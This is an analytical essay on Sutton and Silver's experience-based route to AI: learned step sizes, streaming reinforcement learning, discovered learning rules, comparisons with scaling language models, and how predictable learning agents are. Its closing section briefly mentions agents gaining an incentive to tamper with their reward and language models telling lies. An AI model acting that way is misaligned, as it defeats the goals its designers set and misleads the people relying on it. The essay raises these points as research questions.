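### Forgetting and learned step sizes

A network that can still learn new things may forget old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The researchers didn't test continual backpropagation as a way to prevent this. In the ImageNet experiment, they scored the network only on its current pair of classes. In the 100-class experiment, they kept training it on the old classes so that forgetting wouldn't affect the result.

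Sutton nevertheless told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". He would combine continual backpropagation, or something like it, with OaK's learned step size for each weight. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change only the few weights that need to change.

Sutton published a method for learning step sizes in 1992, called IDBD (Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta). In its original form, the system predicts a number by multiplying each input x by a weight w and adding up the results. It then finds out the correct answer, and the error δ is the correct answer minus the prediction. For each weight, it carries out four updates:

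β ← β + θ × δ × x × h

α ← exp(β)

w ← w + α × δ × x

h ← h × max(0, 1 − αx²) + α × δ × x

The third line is the ordinary correction, with α as this weight's own step size. The last line keeps h, a fading record of the weight's recent changes. The first line compares the present correction with that record. If both point the same way, the weight has been moving too slowly, so β and the step size rise. If they point in opposite directions, the weight has been overshooting, so both fall. The constant θ sets how fast the step size changes. The exponential keeps the step size positive and makes it change by percentages.

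Suppose the only input is always 1, w and h start at 0, the step size α starts at 0.1, and θ = 0.1. The first correct answer is 1, so the error is 1, and both w and h become 0.1. If the next correct answer is also 1, the error is 0.9, β rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009, and the step size rises to about 0.1009. If it is −1, the error is −1.1, β falls by 0.011, and the step size falls to about 0.0989. These changes accumulate over thousands of steps.

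*Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024) compares IDBD with RMSProp and Adam, two standard methods that also adjust the step size of each weight. Those methods rescale updates by a rule of thumb, whereas IDBD adjusts the step sizes to reduce the prediction error. In one test, the correct values of some weights kept flipping while others stayed constant. IDBD learned small step sizes for the constant weights and kept large ones for the flipping weights, as Sutton's cure requires. *MetaOptimize* (2024) shows that IDBD is nearly a special case of a more general method, which can tune other settings and isn't limited to simple weighted sums.

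Such tests fall well short of showing a cure for forgetting in a deep network, where one weight may contribute to many skills and its step size reflects only what has happened so far. A household robot that spends a year outdoors makes no errors in kitchens that could reveal that its kitchen skills are getting worse. Small step sizes would slow the damage, but the robot would have to learn which weights to protect before it went outdoors. Similarly, Javed told Sequoia Capital that he didn't think the new algorithms could simply be applied to an existing LLM, because a network has to learn its step sizes along with its knowledge from the beginning.

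### Learning from each moment once

The Alberta Plan's agent learns from each experience as it happens, while most deep RL systems store experiences in a buffer and train on batches. SAC, a standard algorithm for controlling robots, typically stores a million steps and trains on a random sample of them at each update. Batches average out the noise in single experiences, but a stored experience can be out of date. Kris De Asis, a student of Sutton's, illustrated this at Tsinghua in December 2026 with a penguin whose wing is on fire. 黄 reports that in the example, the penguin's algorithm happens to draw a happy memory of yesterday's fishing, so the penguin goes fishing again.

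In streaming RL, the agent learns from each experience once and then discards it. TD learning worked this way from the start, but it was unreliable with deep networks. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) measured this by running standard algorithms on 58 Atari video games and 50 simulated control tasks with a buffer that held a single step. Even with the best of 30 settings for each algorithm on each task, typical performance was close to that of an agent acting at random. The same algorithms learned well with large buffers.

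Their own method, Stream-X, makes three additions to classic streaming algorithms. It rescales observations and rewards to a standard range, it keeps the signals inside the network in a similar range, and it limits the size of each update. For the last of these, it tracks the largest recent update v to each weight:

v ← max(βv, |u|)

w ← w + α × u / v

Here u is the proposed update, and β, a number below 1, makes the record fade. (This β is unrelated to the β in IDBD.) If u is suddenly 50 times its usual size, v grows to match, so the weight still moves by no more than α. The next few updates are smaller than usual, until v fades.

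Stream-X also uses an eligibility trace, a fading record of which weights affected recent predictions. The trace lets one error correct several recent predictions instead of only the latest, which especially helps an agent that will never see the same experience again.

With one fixed group of settings per algorithm, Stream-X often performed about as well as the standard algorithms with their buffers. One version learned Pong from the pixels on a microcontroller that had 512 kilobytes of memory and also ran the game. It won about 45% of its early games against a scripted opponent and about 97% of its last ones. Another version controlled a real four-legged robot, which learned over 11 hours to turn to face a chosen direction while people and equipment moved around the laboratory. Other researchers had already trained the robot's vision network on images, and it stayed frozen while the robot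 learned.

The closest test of continual learning again used the simulated ant, on a floor that switched between high grip and almost none every 2 million steps. SAC learned to walk on the first floor, but its performance collapsed at the first switch and never properly recovered. The streaming agent recovered each time, and by the end of each return to a floor it performed at least as well as it had on the previous visit. Elsayed and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had kept its old way of walking or relearned it, so the test doesn't settle whether it forgets. They also didn't run PPO with continual backpropagation, which had largely kept its plasticity on a similar task, so it isn't clear which remedy works better.

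Stream-X is closer to a combination of techniques than to a general principle. When the researchers removed one technique at a time, those that were essential for one task often made little difference to another. They don't claim that every technique is necessary, or that no other combination would work.

Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, replaced part of the recipe with a simpler idea. Several of them, including Sutton and De Asis, are affiliated with the Openmind Research Institute. They choose how far a prediction should move and then work out the step size that moves it that far. For basic TD learning, the step size is:

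α = η / (squared length of the gradient)

The gradient measures how much the prediction changes with each weight, and η is the fraction of the error to remove. Take the chess position from earlier, where the TD error was 0.22, and let η = 0.5. If the squared length of the gradient is 4, the step size is 0.125. If it is 0.01, the step size is 50. In both cases, the prediction moves by about 0.11, half the error. With an ordinary fixed step size, it would have moved 400 times as far in the first case as in the second.

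This gives the designer direct control over the current prediction, but not over what the network predicts in other situations. A step size of 50 can change those predictions greatly, which Sharifnassab and colleagues list as an open problem. The version that adjusts the agent's policy can also, in principle, favour the worse of two actions, because its step size depends on which action the agent happened to take. It still performed well in their tests.

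### What the figure of 1/140 measures

According to 黄, De Asis said at Tsinghua that streaming RL had matched mainstream methods such as SAC with about 1/140 of the computing power. This agrees with an estimate by Sharifnassab and colleagues, who counted the arithmetic in one update. If every network has N weights, their streaming agent needs about 46N operations per update. SAC needs about 6,433N, or about 140 times as many, because it trains three networks on a batch of 256 stored experiences and runs two more.

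Almost all of the reduction in operations comes from removing the batch. Counted the same way, SAC with a batch of one would need about 58N operations, only slightly more than the streaming agent. But SAC doesn't learn with a buffer of one, so learning without a batch is a real achievement.

Sharifnassab and colleagues also compared the two agents at equal total computation. The streaming agent took 5 million steps in each task, while SAC had enough computation for only about 36,000. The streaming agent scored far higher in all six tasks, including 5,513 to SAC's 144 with the ant and 6,227 to 402 with a simulated humanoid.

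But this comparison favours the streaming agent, because it treats computation as scarce and experience as unlimited. That is reasonable in a fast simulator, but a physical robot has to take every step in real time, and SAC learns more from each step by replaying it about 256 times on average. When both agents had the same amount of experience, Sharifnassab and colleagues found that theirs closed "most of the gap" with replay-based training in several tasks. The claim that streaming matched SAC is therefore true only of some tasks. The figure of 1/140 refers only to the computation per update, so it doesn't show how much less computation intelligence in general could require.

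Someone at Tsinghua asked De Asis why anyone should use streaming in games where batch methods score higher. He said that batch methods can do very well when a system stops learning once it is in use, but that streaming is for machines that must keep adapting. He also called learning from one experience at a time an extreme setting that he and his colleagues had chosen for research, and said an agent could store some experiences for later.

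### A learning rule found by machine

People devised all the learning rules described so far. In *DiscoRL* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind team that included David Silver had a machine find one.

In their method, a neural network called the meta-network replaces the usual equations. It receives an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change. At first the meta-network is random, so the agents that use it learn nothing useful. Many agents use it at once, each in its own environment. The researchers measure how well the agents perform, calculate what small change to the meta-network would have made them perform better, and make that change. After many repetitions, the meta-network becomes an effective learning rule that can train new agents in new environments.

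The agents also make some predictions whose meaning nobody specified. During the search, some of these came to carry information about upcoming events, such as large rewards. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, 2020), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, described a search that found its own alternative to the value function.

The first of the new rules, Disco57, came from training on 57 Atari games. It also worked on two collections of quite different games that were not used in its training. Adding those collections to the training produced a stronger rule, Disco103. Across a range of benchmarks, the discovered rules beat or were competitive with the best human-designed rules.

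This supports one of the programme's assumptions, that a learning rule can be general, because a rule that developed on Atari games could train agents with different observations and actions. It's less clear that anyone understands the rule. A person can write TD learning on one line and work through it by hand, whereas Disco103 is a trained network with its own memory. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) calls its internal workings an "uninspected black box".

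Luo tried to find out what the memory does by interfering with it. In one test, Luo multiplied all the rewards in a simple ball-catching game by a constant. With its memory intact, the rule still trained good players when the constant was between 0.001 and 1,000. When Luo reset the memory after every update, the range shrank to between 1 and 1,000. The memory therefore helps the rule work when rewards are very small. In another test, Luo reversed the game's controls partway through. Agents trained by Disco103 seemed to recover better than those trained by DQN, a standard algorithm with a large buffer of past experiences. When Luo gave both the same buffer size, DQN did slightly better. Most of Disco103's apparent adaptability had come from its smaller buffer, which left fewer old experiences to unlearn.

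Luo had the complete rule and could run it at will, but still had to do experiments to learn basic facts about it, much as a biologist would with a fly. So finding a rule by search gives researchers something to study, but not an understanding of it. Such study has succeeded in at least one case, where researchers analysed a learned update rule and used what they found to write a new algorithm as an explicit formula, which also performed well.

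Other searches produce rules that people can read. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), an LLM proposes changes to the code of standard RL algorithms, and training runs determine which changes are kept. Independent searches produced similar mechanisms, such as value targets that depend on how far training has progressed. Readable code is easier to test and adapt than a meta-network, but reading it may not show why it works better than the code it replaced.

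Sutton's bitter lesson is that search and learning tend to work better than human design, which is awkward for the programme. If this also applies to learning rules, machines may find better ones than people do, and the best rule may be too complicated to put into words. The environments used to find the rule would also shape it, which blurs the line between principles and contents. The core design might still fit on five pages, but those pages would describe how to search for a learning rule, not the rule itself.

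### Planning with a learned model

Two well-known systems have learned a model and then planned with it, although Sutton remarked that no agent in the field had done so. Both are much larger than his own grid experiments.

MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games without being given the rules, apart from which moves were legal in the current position. It turns what it observes into an internal state. For each action it considers, its model predicts the next internal state and the reward, and estimates that state's value and which actions look promising there. MuZero uses these predictions to search through many possible continuations before each move. It played the board games at least as well as AlphaZero, an earlier system that was given the rules.

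The other is Dreamer, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, whose third version appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Dreamer learns a model of its environment, then improves its policy and value function on short imagined sequences. It doesn't search before it acts, but the Alberta Plan's agent does its planning in the background too, so this should count as planning by Sutton's own standard. Dreamer handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings, and it learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples.

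Javed's narrower claim, that nobody has done this with abstractions the agent discovered itself, depends on what counts as an abstraction. MuZero's internal states are abstract in the sense that they don't have to describe the board or the screen. The system learns to represent whatever helps it predict rewards, values and moves. If such states count as abstractions, MuZero refutes the narrower claim as well.

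But Javed went on to contrast human models with models of what happens in the next second or millisecond, so he seems to have meant abstraction over time. On that reading, MuZero and Dreamer aren't counterexamples, because both predict one action at a time. Neither invents skills, such as opening a door, and plans with them as single steps, as OaK's agent would. Both also train on stored experience, which the Alberta Plan's agent doesn't do.

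Planning with a learned model is therefore well established, but evidence is still missing on where the model's larger steps come from. To meet Javed's standard, an experiment would need an agent that finds its own subproblems in a world too large for a person to list them, and plans better with the resulting options than with single actions.

### From small networks to a trillion parameters

Constantin reported that when Sutton announced Oak Lab, he wrote that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need a thorough reworking. Sutton and Javed told Sequoia Capital that they hoped to combine learned step sizes with the continual renewal of units within a couple of years, and Sutton expected this to produce "massively superior" continual learning. Javed warned that performance would almost certainly get worse before it got better, and thought the large AI companies were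 too tied to their products to accept that. He may be right, but poor early results would be expected whether or not the approach eventually works, so the programme is hard to judge from outside.

Their energy target also rests partly on evidence and partly on hope. Sutton reasoned that if computers become about 100 times more efficient in ten years, a mind that runs on 20 watts by then would need 2,000 watts today. Javed thought the right algorithm could need less than that even on today's computers. The streaming experiments show that an agent can learn with little computation, but the networks in Sharifnassab and colleagues' control tasks had two hidden layers of 128 units each, or tens of thousands of weights. Oak Lab's target of a trillion weights is tens of millions of times larger.

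## How does this route to capable AI compare with scaling language models?

Language models are far ahead on demonstrated ability. No agent trained only on its own experience comes close to their range, and by late 2026 they had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The case for the principles programme rests mostly on a forecast. Sutton and Silver expect systems that learn for themselves to overtake those that rely on human knowledge, as they believe has happened several times before.

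### The Bitter Lesson

The forecast rests on Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which describes a pattern Sutton saw repeatedly in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a rival approach overtakes theirs by using search and learning, two general methods that keep improving as computing gets cheaper. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes.

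Sutton told Sequoia Capital that LLMs are a positive example of the lesson because a general method, given enormous computation, produced much more capable systems. He expects them to also become a negative example because the method relies on human writing, and the internet is finite. He called LLMs an "amazing scientific breakthrough" in the use of language, but put language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". That figure is a judgement about what is missing, since nobody can measure intelligence in percentages.

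The essay supports the positive half of this verdict better than the negative half. The speech recognisers that Sutton praised learned from huge sets of speech that people had recorded and transcribed, and the vision networks learned largely from photographs that people had labelled. These cases show that learning beats hand-written rules, but not that learning works better without human data. Of Sutton's four examples, only Go tests that second claim. Sutton also told Patel that the lesson is an observation about one period of history and needn't hold for the next 70 years.

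### Go without human games

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that Silver led, first learned to imitate moves from human games and then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games, starting with only the rules and random play.

Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, credit this change with raising the program's Elo rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. (Both work for Sequoia Capital, which has invested in Silver's company.) Elo ratings predict results from the difference d between two players:

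expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a difference of 1,300 points, the weaker player can expect to win about one game in 1,800.

But AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and a better learning algorithm. DeepMind's 2017 paper compares it more fairly with AlphaGo Master, a version that had the same improvements but was first trained on human games. Master reached a rating of 4,858 and Zero 5,185. That 327-point gap implies Zero would win about 87% of their games, and it won 89 out of 100. So training without human data was accompanied by a real improvement, but most of the 1,300-point gain had other causes.

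AlphaZero then used the same approach for chess and shogi as well as Go. Sutton, who plays chess, told Patel he was impressed by how it sacrificed pieces for a positional advantage that helped it only much later.

Board games suit this kind of learning unusually well. The rules give the program a perfect model of its world, and the result of each game is clear. Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength. Even when two beginners make random moves, one of them wins, so the program can learn from the first game onwards. Few tasks outside games have this property. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that such agents never progressed from simulated problems with one precise reward to open-ended real-world problems.

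They were also narrow. Patel relayed the philosopher Toby Ord's point that MuZero was a general method for training specialists, with a separate network for each game. Sutton replied that DeepMind hadn't been trying to build one agent for all the games. He added that no current method, including those behind LLMs, reliably makes a network generalise well, and that networks that do generalise well do so because researchers tinkered until they did. He may be right about the cause, but a single LLM can write code, poems and proofs, and no agent trained only by trial and error has shown anything like that breadth.

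### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton proposed combining the breadth of LLMs with AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself. They expect future agents to differ from the LLMs of 2025 in four ways. An agent looking for a stronger material can serve as an example.

The agent would have one long stream of experience instead of many short conversations, so it could spend months on the search and use what it learned from each failure. It would act on the world directly, for example by running simulations or controlling a robotic arm in a laboratory. Its reward would come from measured results, such as the strength of each sample. Who chooses the measurements and how people could correct them are safety questions. The agent would plan by predicting the effects of its own actions, perhaps reasoning in a form more efficient than human language.

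The change in reward matters most to Silver and Sutton's argument about capability. An agent can learn that a strange-looking cake recipe is delicious if people eat the cake and report how it tasted, but not if an expert scores the recipe by reading it. Silver and Sutton conclude that training on people's advance judgements limits an agent's capability, because the agent can't discover strategies that its judges underrate.

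Their main evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. This is impressive evidence for learning from experience, but AlphaProof still started from human work.

The paper is also more favorable to LLMs than either author's company is. Silver and Sutton believed that current technology, with well-chosen algorithms, was already a sufficient foundation. They allowed for agents that use an LLM to choose or simulate actions, and they saw LLMs that operate a computer as an early sign of the new era. A year later, Sutton was calling for deep learning to be thoroughly reworked, and Ineffable planned a "superlearner" with no pre-training and no human data at all. Many LLM developers would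 accept the paper's claim that future systems will learn mostly from experience, so the dispute is over whether those systems should start from human text.

### The value of a head start

Patel argued to Sutton that pre-training on human text gives a model a reasonable first approach to a problem, so it gets some answers right, and RL can then build on those successes.

A rough calculation shows how much pre-training can matter to reinforcement learning. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, with 1,000 possible steps at each point, and only one sequence works. An agent that chooses at random will find it about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. Suppose a model pre-trained on human mathematics succeeds once in 100 attempts. GRPO compares a group of answers to the same question, say 16 of them. If every answer fails, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from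 them. The random agent would therefore never start learning, but the pre-trained model soon would, because about 15% of its groups would contain a success.

An agent that doesn't learn from human text would need another way to start learning. It could begin with much easier problems, play against itself where the task allows, or reward itself for learning progress, as Sutton suggests. These methods may work, but each has to replace a great deal of help that text readily provides.

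Sutton gave Patel two reasons for rejecting the head start. The first was that prior knowledge has to be knowledge of something, and an LLM imitating text has no goal by which to tell right from wrong. This objection is much weaker once RL supplies a goal, because the model can then test what it learned from text and correct it. The second was that starting with human knowledge has "always turned out to be bad" in practice. His admittedly speculative explanation was that researchers become attached to that knowledge. But he told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends".

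Sutton also pointed out that digital minds can be copied. If one agent learned about the world from scratch, every later agent could start with a copy of what it knew. He thought this would save far more than learning from people would. A slow start would then be acceptable, provided that the first agent succeeds.

LLM developers hope to get past the limits of internet data with synthetic data, which are training examples generated by a program. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this is "a big mistake" because such a program describes a small world, while the real one includes things like the wear in a robot's motors and the thoughts of the people the robot deals with. Javed added that human experts have to decide which synthetic data are good. For a drone that navigates by echoes, someone would first have to work out what the right data looked like, but a drone that learned from its own flights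 would not need this help. Huang, their interviewer, suggested that developers could instead measure which data improve the model.

The strength of this objection depends on how the data are generated. Silver and Sutton reject any *static* procedure for generating data, because an improving agent will outgrow it. AlphaProof's 100 million proofs were also machine-generated, but they became harder as the system improved, and a checker rejected the errors. LLM developers can do the same wherever they have a reliable check. Sutton's objection is stronger for physical and social tasks, where the generator can be wrong without anyone noticing. The objection that any simulation is tiny compared with the real world also applies to Ineffable, whose superlearner is to learn "in a world built to teach it", in Huang and Lin's words.

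### What the results of late 2026 refute

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months.

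These results are discoveries by any ordinary standard, and they came from systems built on generative AI. That is hard to reconcile with Sutton's strongest statements. Months earlier, in June 2026, he had argued that generative AI can't evaluate its own outputs and therefore can't make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*.

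The proofs don't show that imitation alone is enough, because leading models combine human text with a great deal of RL. Silver and Sutton had said only that imitating people "in isolation" was unlikely to produce superhuman ability, so both camps can cite the proofs as support. To find out how much the text contributed, researchers would need a comparison like the one between AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, with the same RL applied to a network that had not been trained on any text.

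Sutton also discounts success in mathematics because it comes with a ready-made model. In the proof-checking language Lean, a state of the proof is a list of what is known and what remains to be shown. Suppose a = 2m and b = 2n, and the goal is to show that a + b is even. If the agent substitutes for a and b, Lean returns the new goal of showing that 2m + 2n is even. A failed attempt uses only computation, and the result of every step is certain, whereas no program can tell someone for certain whether a new job will make them happy. Sutton told Patel that mathematics is closer to "standard planning", because the agent doesn't have to discover what its actions do.

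This is a good reason not to assume that progress in mathematics will carry over to everything else. The achievement still isn't routine, because knowing the legal moves doesn't tell a mathematician which idea to try, just as knowing the rules of Go doesn't make anyone a champion. At least one of the new proofs was apparently not found by stepping through Lean, since OpenAI's models found their proof of the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October and the Lean version followed a day later.

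Software offers similar advantages, since a model can run its code and see what happens. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated the time horizons of public models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025, and had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. This is difficult to reconcile with Sutton's view that LLMs merely say what a person would say, because a model that works through more than a day's worth of software engineering has to notice when something fails and try something else.

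The models did less well on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Ordinary research work is also harder than benchmarks suggest. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents completed about 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such company data with extrapolations based on METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizon was 33 times the one inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google.

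Todd (2026) replies in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that being worse at something is different from improving slowly at it. Todd thinks LLMs are only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, because the same training methods work but take longer, and skills learned on checkable tasks partly carry over. OpenAI's 46%, up from 23% in March, partly fits this view. But someone still has to find a usable signal for each new kind of task, and Silver and Sutton's agents would need one too.

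ARC-AGI-3 tests the programme's criticism of LLMs more directly than mathematics does. It consists of small game-like worlds without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. When it appeared in March 2026, people could solve every world and the leading models scored below 1%, as the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%, according to two reviews by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

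Sutton had told Patel that LLMs are not surprised by what happens next and make no changes because of it. A player like that could hardly discover hidden rules, so these scores show that the claim is wrong about what current models can do within a task. But the games' worlds are small enough for people to solve in one sitting, whereas the big world hypothesis concerns worlds that no agent can master. A model with fixed weights also holds what it learns about a game only in its context, the text and images it is currently working with, and loses that knowledge when the context is gone.

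### Learning after release

Sutton's remaining complaint is that an LLM's weights stay fixed in use. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Javed accepted that new context changes what a model does, but argued that some changes have to go deeper. His example was people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk. Over two or three years they learn to do it by watching their feet, replacing a way of walking that had worked all their lives. Sutton similarly argued that an LLM formed its concepts by changing its weights during training, and he sees no reason why that should happen only once.

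Whether adaptation in context counts as learning depends partly on the definition. In a footnote to their 2025 paper, Silver and Sutton wrote that an RL algorithm may adapt "by any means", including in context. By that standard, a model that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game is learning from experience. The practical difference is how much it can retain and for how long. A model can use notes to remember what a client prefers, but it's less clear that notes could replace two years of relearning how to walk.

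Periodic retraining narrows the gap, but it leaves people in charge of keeping the model's knowledge correct. Sutton said that developers check an LLM's knowledge during post-training and then freeze it. Oak Lab's biggest ambition, he said, is a mind that keeps its own knowledge consistent while continuing to learn, without "drifting off into crazy land". LLMs mostly lack this ability, and the programme hasn't yet produced it at scale either.

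### Data, energy and human help

LLMs need far more text than people do. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day would take in about 220 million by the age of 20, while an LLM may train on trillions. But agents that learn by trial and error have also needed enormous amounts of data. AlphaGo Zero played almost 5 million games in its first three days of training. A professional who played ten games a day for 40 years would play about 146,000. Removing human data has so far meant replacing it with even more data of another kind, which is much easier to generate in a simulator than anywhere else.

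It also isn't clear that human text is running out as a source of progress. Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that progress from supervised learning on human data alone was "demonstrably slowing". But in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that the error of its base models in predicting unseen text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Better algorithms may explain this, since they can learn more from the same amount of text. Sutton is right that the internet is finite, but his argument doesn't establish when that limit will matter.

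The energy comparison is between LLMs, which already do useful work in data centres, and Oak Lab's 20-watt mind, which is still only a target. Part of the saving Sutton hopes for would come from hardware. In July 2026 he told Yicai that conventional computers waste energy moving data between memory and processor, and that machines that leave the data in place and work in parallel could be vastly more efficient. LLMs could presumably run on such machines, since they are also neural networks. Only savings from better learning algorithms would favour the programme, and so far the evidence for those comes from small networks.

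Both routes depend on people. LLMs need them for text, examples of good answers and many of the scores used in RL. An experience-based agent would need someone to choose its reward and, in Ineffable's case, to build its world. Silver and Sutton note that a dog learns entirely from experience, but that people are part of that experience. An agent could learn from books or conversation in the same way. Unlike an LLM, it would test what people say against results rather than treat it as the pattern to copy.

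### LeCun's third route

Yann LeCun, also a Turing Award winner, agrees with Sutton that LLMs lack an adequate model of the world, but thinks machines should learn one mainly by watching. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed systems that learn to predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel. They would then plan by predicting the results of different actions and choosing the action that best meets their objectives.

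Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), which LeCun helped to develop, is a small working example. Its developers trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects. It needed little robot data because it had already learned a lot from the video. Sutton also wants abstract models, but his agent would learn them from the consequences of its own actions, and reward would play a much larger part. Still, he told Yicai that LeCun's new company was one of several founded to pursue learning from experience.

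### Money and dates

Investors have begun to back these alternatives. Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in a seed round (the first stage of outside investment) co-led by Sequoia Capital. Huang and Lin describe the bet as "genuinely contrarian" and the timeline to superintelligence as uncertain. The size of the round shows that investors take Silver's record seriously, but it isn't evidence that his method will work.

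Oak Lab, based in Toronto, is at an earlier stage. Sutton and Javed founded it in July 2026, and that month Sutton told Yicai that fundraising was going well but no deals were final. He said Oak Lab would patent some of its ideas to pay for research, while the non-profit Openmind Research Institute would continue to share knowledge openly. Javed told Sequoia Capital that they would start with a small team, because everyone they hire has to come to share their view of the problem.

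Sutton told Yicai he expects learning from experience to be as widely accepted within eight years as LLMs are now. He cited 2040 as the industry's median estimate for general intelligence, give or take ten years in one direction and twenty in the other. According to 黄, Sutton said at Tsinghua in December that understanding intelligence and building something smarter than people might take 15 years rather than 50.

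The programme may not have that much time. Todd thinks four more years of current trends would probably make AI superhuman at many tasks that are hard to check. He also thinks the results of research into more efficient learning algorithms can be checked, so LLMs may find the kind of algorithm Sutton is looking for before Oak Lab does.

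## Does understanding how an agent learns let people predict what it will do?

People who understand how an agent learns can predict some things about it, such as whether its value estimates will converge and what would give it an incentive to tamper with its reward. They can predict much less about what the agent will come to know or how it will behave in a particular situation. To find that out, researchers have had to study the trained agent itself, and even those who studied superhuman Go programs closely missed a serious weakness for years.

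### The learning rule and the learned mind

A learning rule is the procedure that changes an agent's weights. The learned mind is the resulting weights, together with the knowledge, habits and subgoals they encode.

Someone who knows the TD rule can work out by hand how one experience changes one estimate. To predict the same estimate a year from now, they would also need to know everything the agent will experience in that year. Those experiences depend on what the agent does, which depends on its changing estimates.

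LLM developers know exactly how pre-training adjusts the weights, and the rule is about as simple as TD learning. But nobody could have worked out from the rule alone which proofs a model would find or which lies it would tell. So if the principles programme's agents are to be more predictable than LLMs, it has to be because of something in their design other than a simple, known learning rule.

Knowing a system's rules also does not always make its behavior predictable. The rules of Conway's Game of Life take only a few lines to write down, yet mathematicians have proved that no general method can determine whether any given pattern will eventually die out. For some patterns, the only way to find out is to run them.

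People often make good predictions without following every detail. Engineers can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules, and a spectator who can't guess a chess champion's next move can still be sure that the champion will beat a beginner. The case that learning agents are predictable depends on finding similar regularities in them.

### What the design makes visible

In the Alberta Plan, Sutton and colleagues write that the reward "defines the ultimate goal of the agent". If the agent learns well, an observer who knows the reward can rule out a lot of behaviour, because the agent should soon stop doing anything that reduces its reward and brings nothing in return.

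The agent also has separate parts, so an inspector could use the household robot's world model to predict what would happen if the robot rammed the kitchen door, and then use its value function to estimate how good the result would be. In an LLM, knowledge of the world and tendencies to act are mixed in the same weights. OaK would also keep a list of its options and the feature each one is meant to achieve, so its subgoals would be easier to find than an LLM's.

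The general value functions in step 3 of the plan could be especially useful. Suppose the designers had the robot predict the greatest force with which it will touch a person in the next minute. Because they had chosen the signal, they would know what the prediction meant even if they did not understand the network that made it. They could then have the robot stop whenever the predicted force was too high. This would work only for dangers the designers had thought of and could measure, and only as well as the robot could predict them.

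Most of what OaK learns would have no such label. An inspector might use the design to find that option 212 pursues feature 4,817, but would still have to work out what feature 4,817 represents.

### When an estimate runs away

Theory can also reveal a failure before anyone builds the agent. The second edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook (2018) gives a small example. A system estimates the values of two states with a single weight w. It values state 1 at w and state 2 at 2w. State 1 always leads to state 2, with no reward, so the TD error in state 1 is:

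δ = 0 + γ × 2w − w = (2γ − 1)w

With step size α, the update is:

new w = w + α(2γ − 1)w

If γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the updated weight is w + 0.1 × 0.8w, or 1.08w. If the system repeatedly updates only state 1, w doubles about every nine updates. Starting from 1, it passes 2,000 within 100 updates. Each update moves w towards 0.9 × 2w, but it also raises that target by more than it raises w.

According to the formula, the weight grows without limit exactly when γ is above 0.5 and w does not start at 0. A smaller step size only slows the growth.

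The problem disappears if the system also learns from state 2. Suppose state 2 ends the episode with no reward, so both true values are 0. The error in the estimate for state 2 is then −2w. That estimate changes by 2 when w changes by 1, so the correction to w is 0.1 × (−2w) × 2 = −0.4w. A pass through both states multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.6, or 0.648, so repeated passes shrink both estimates toward 0.

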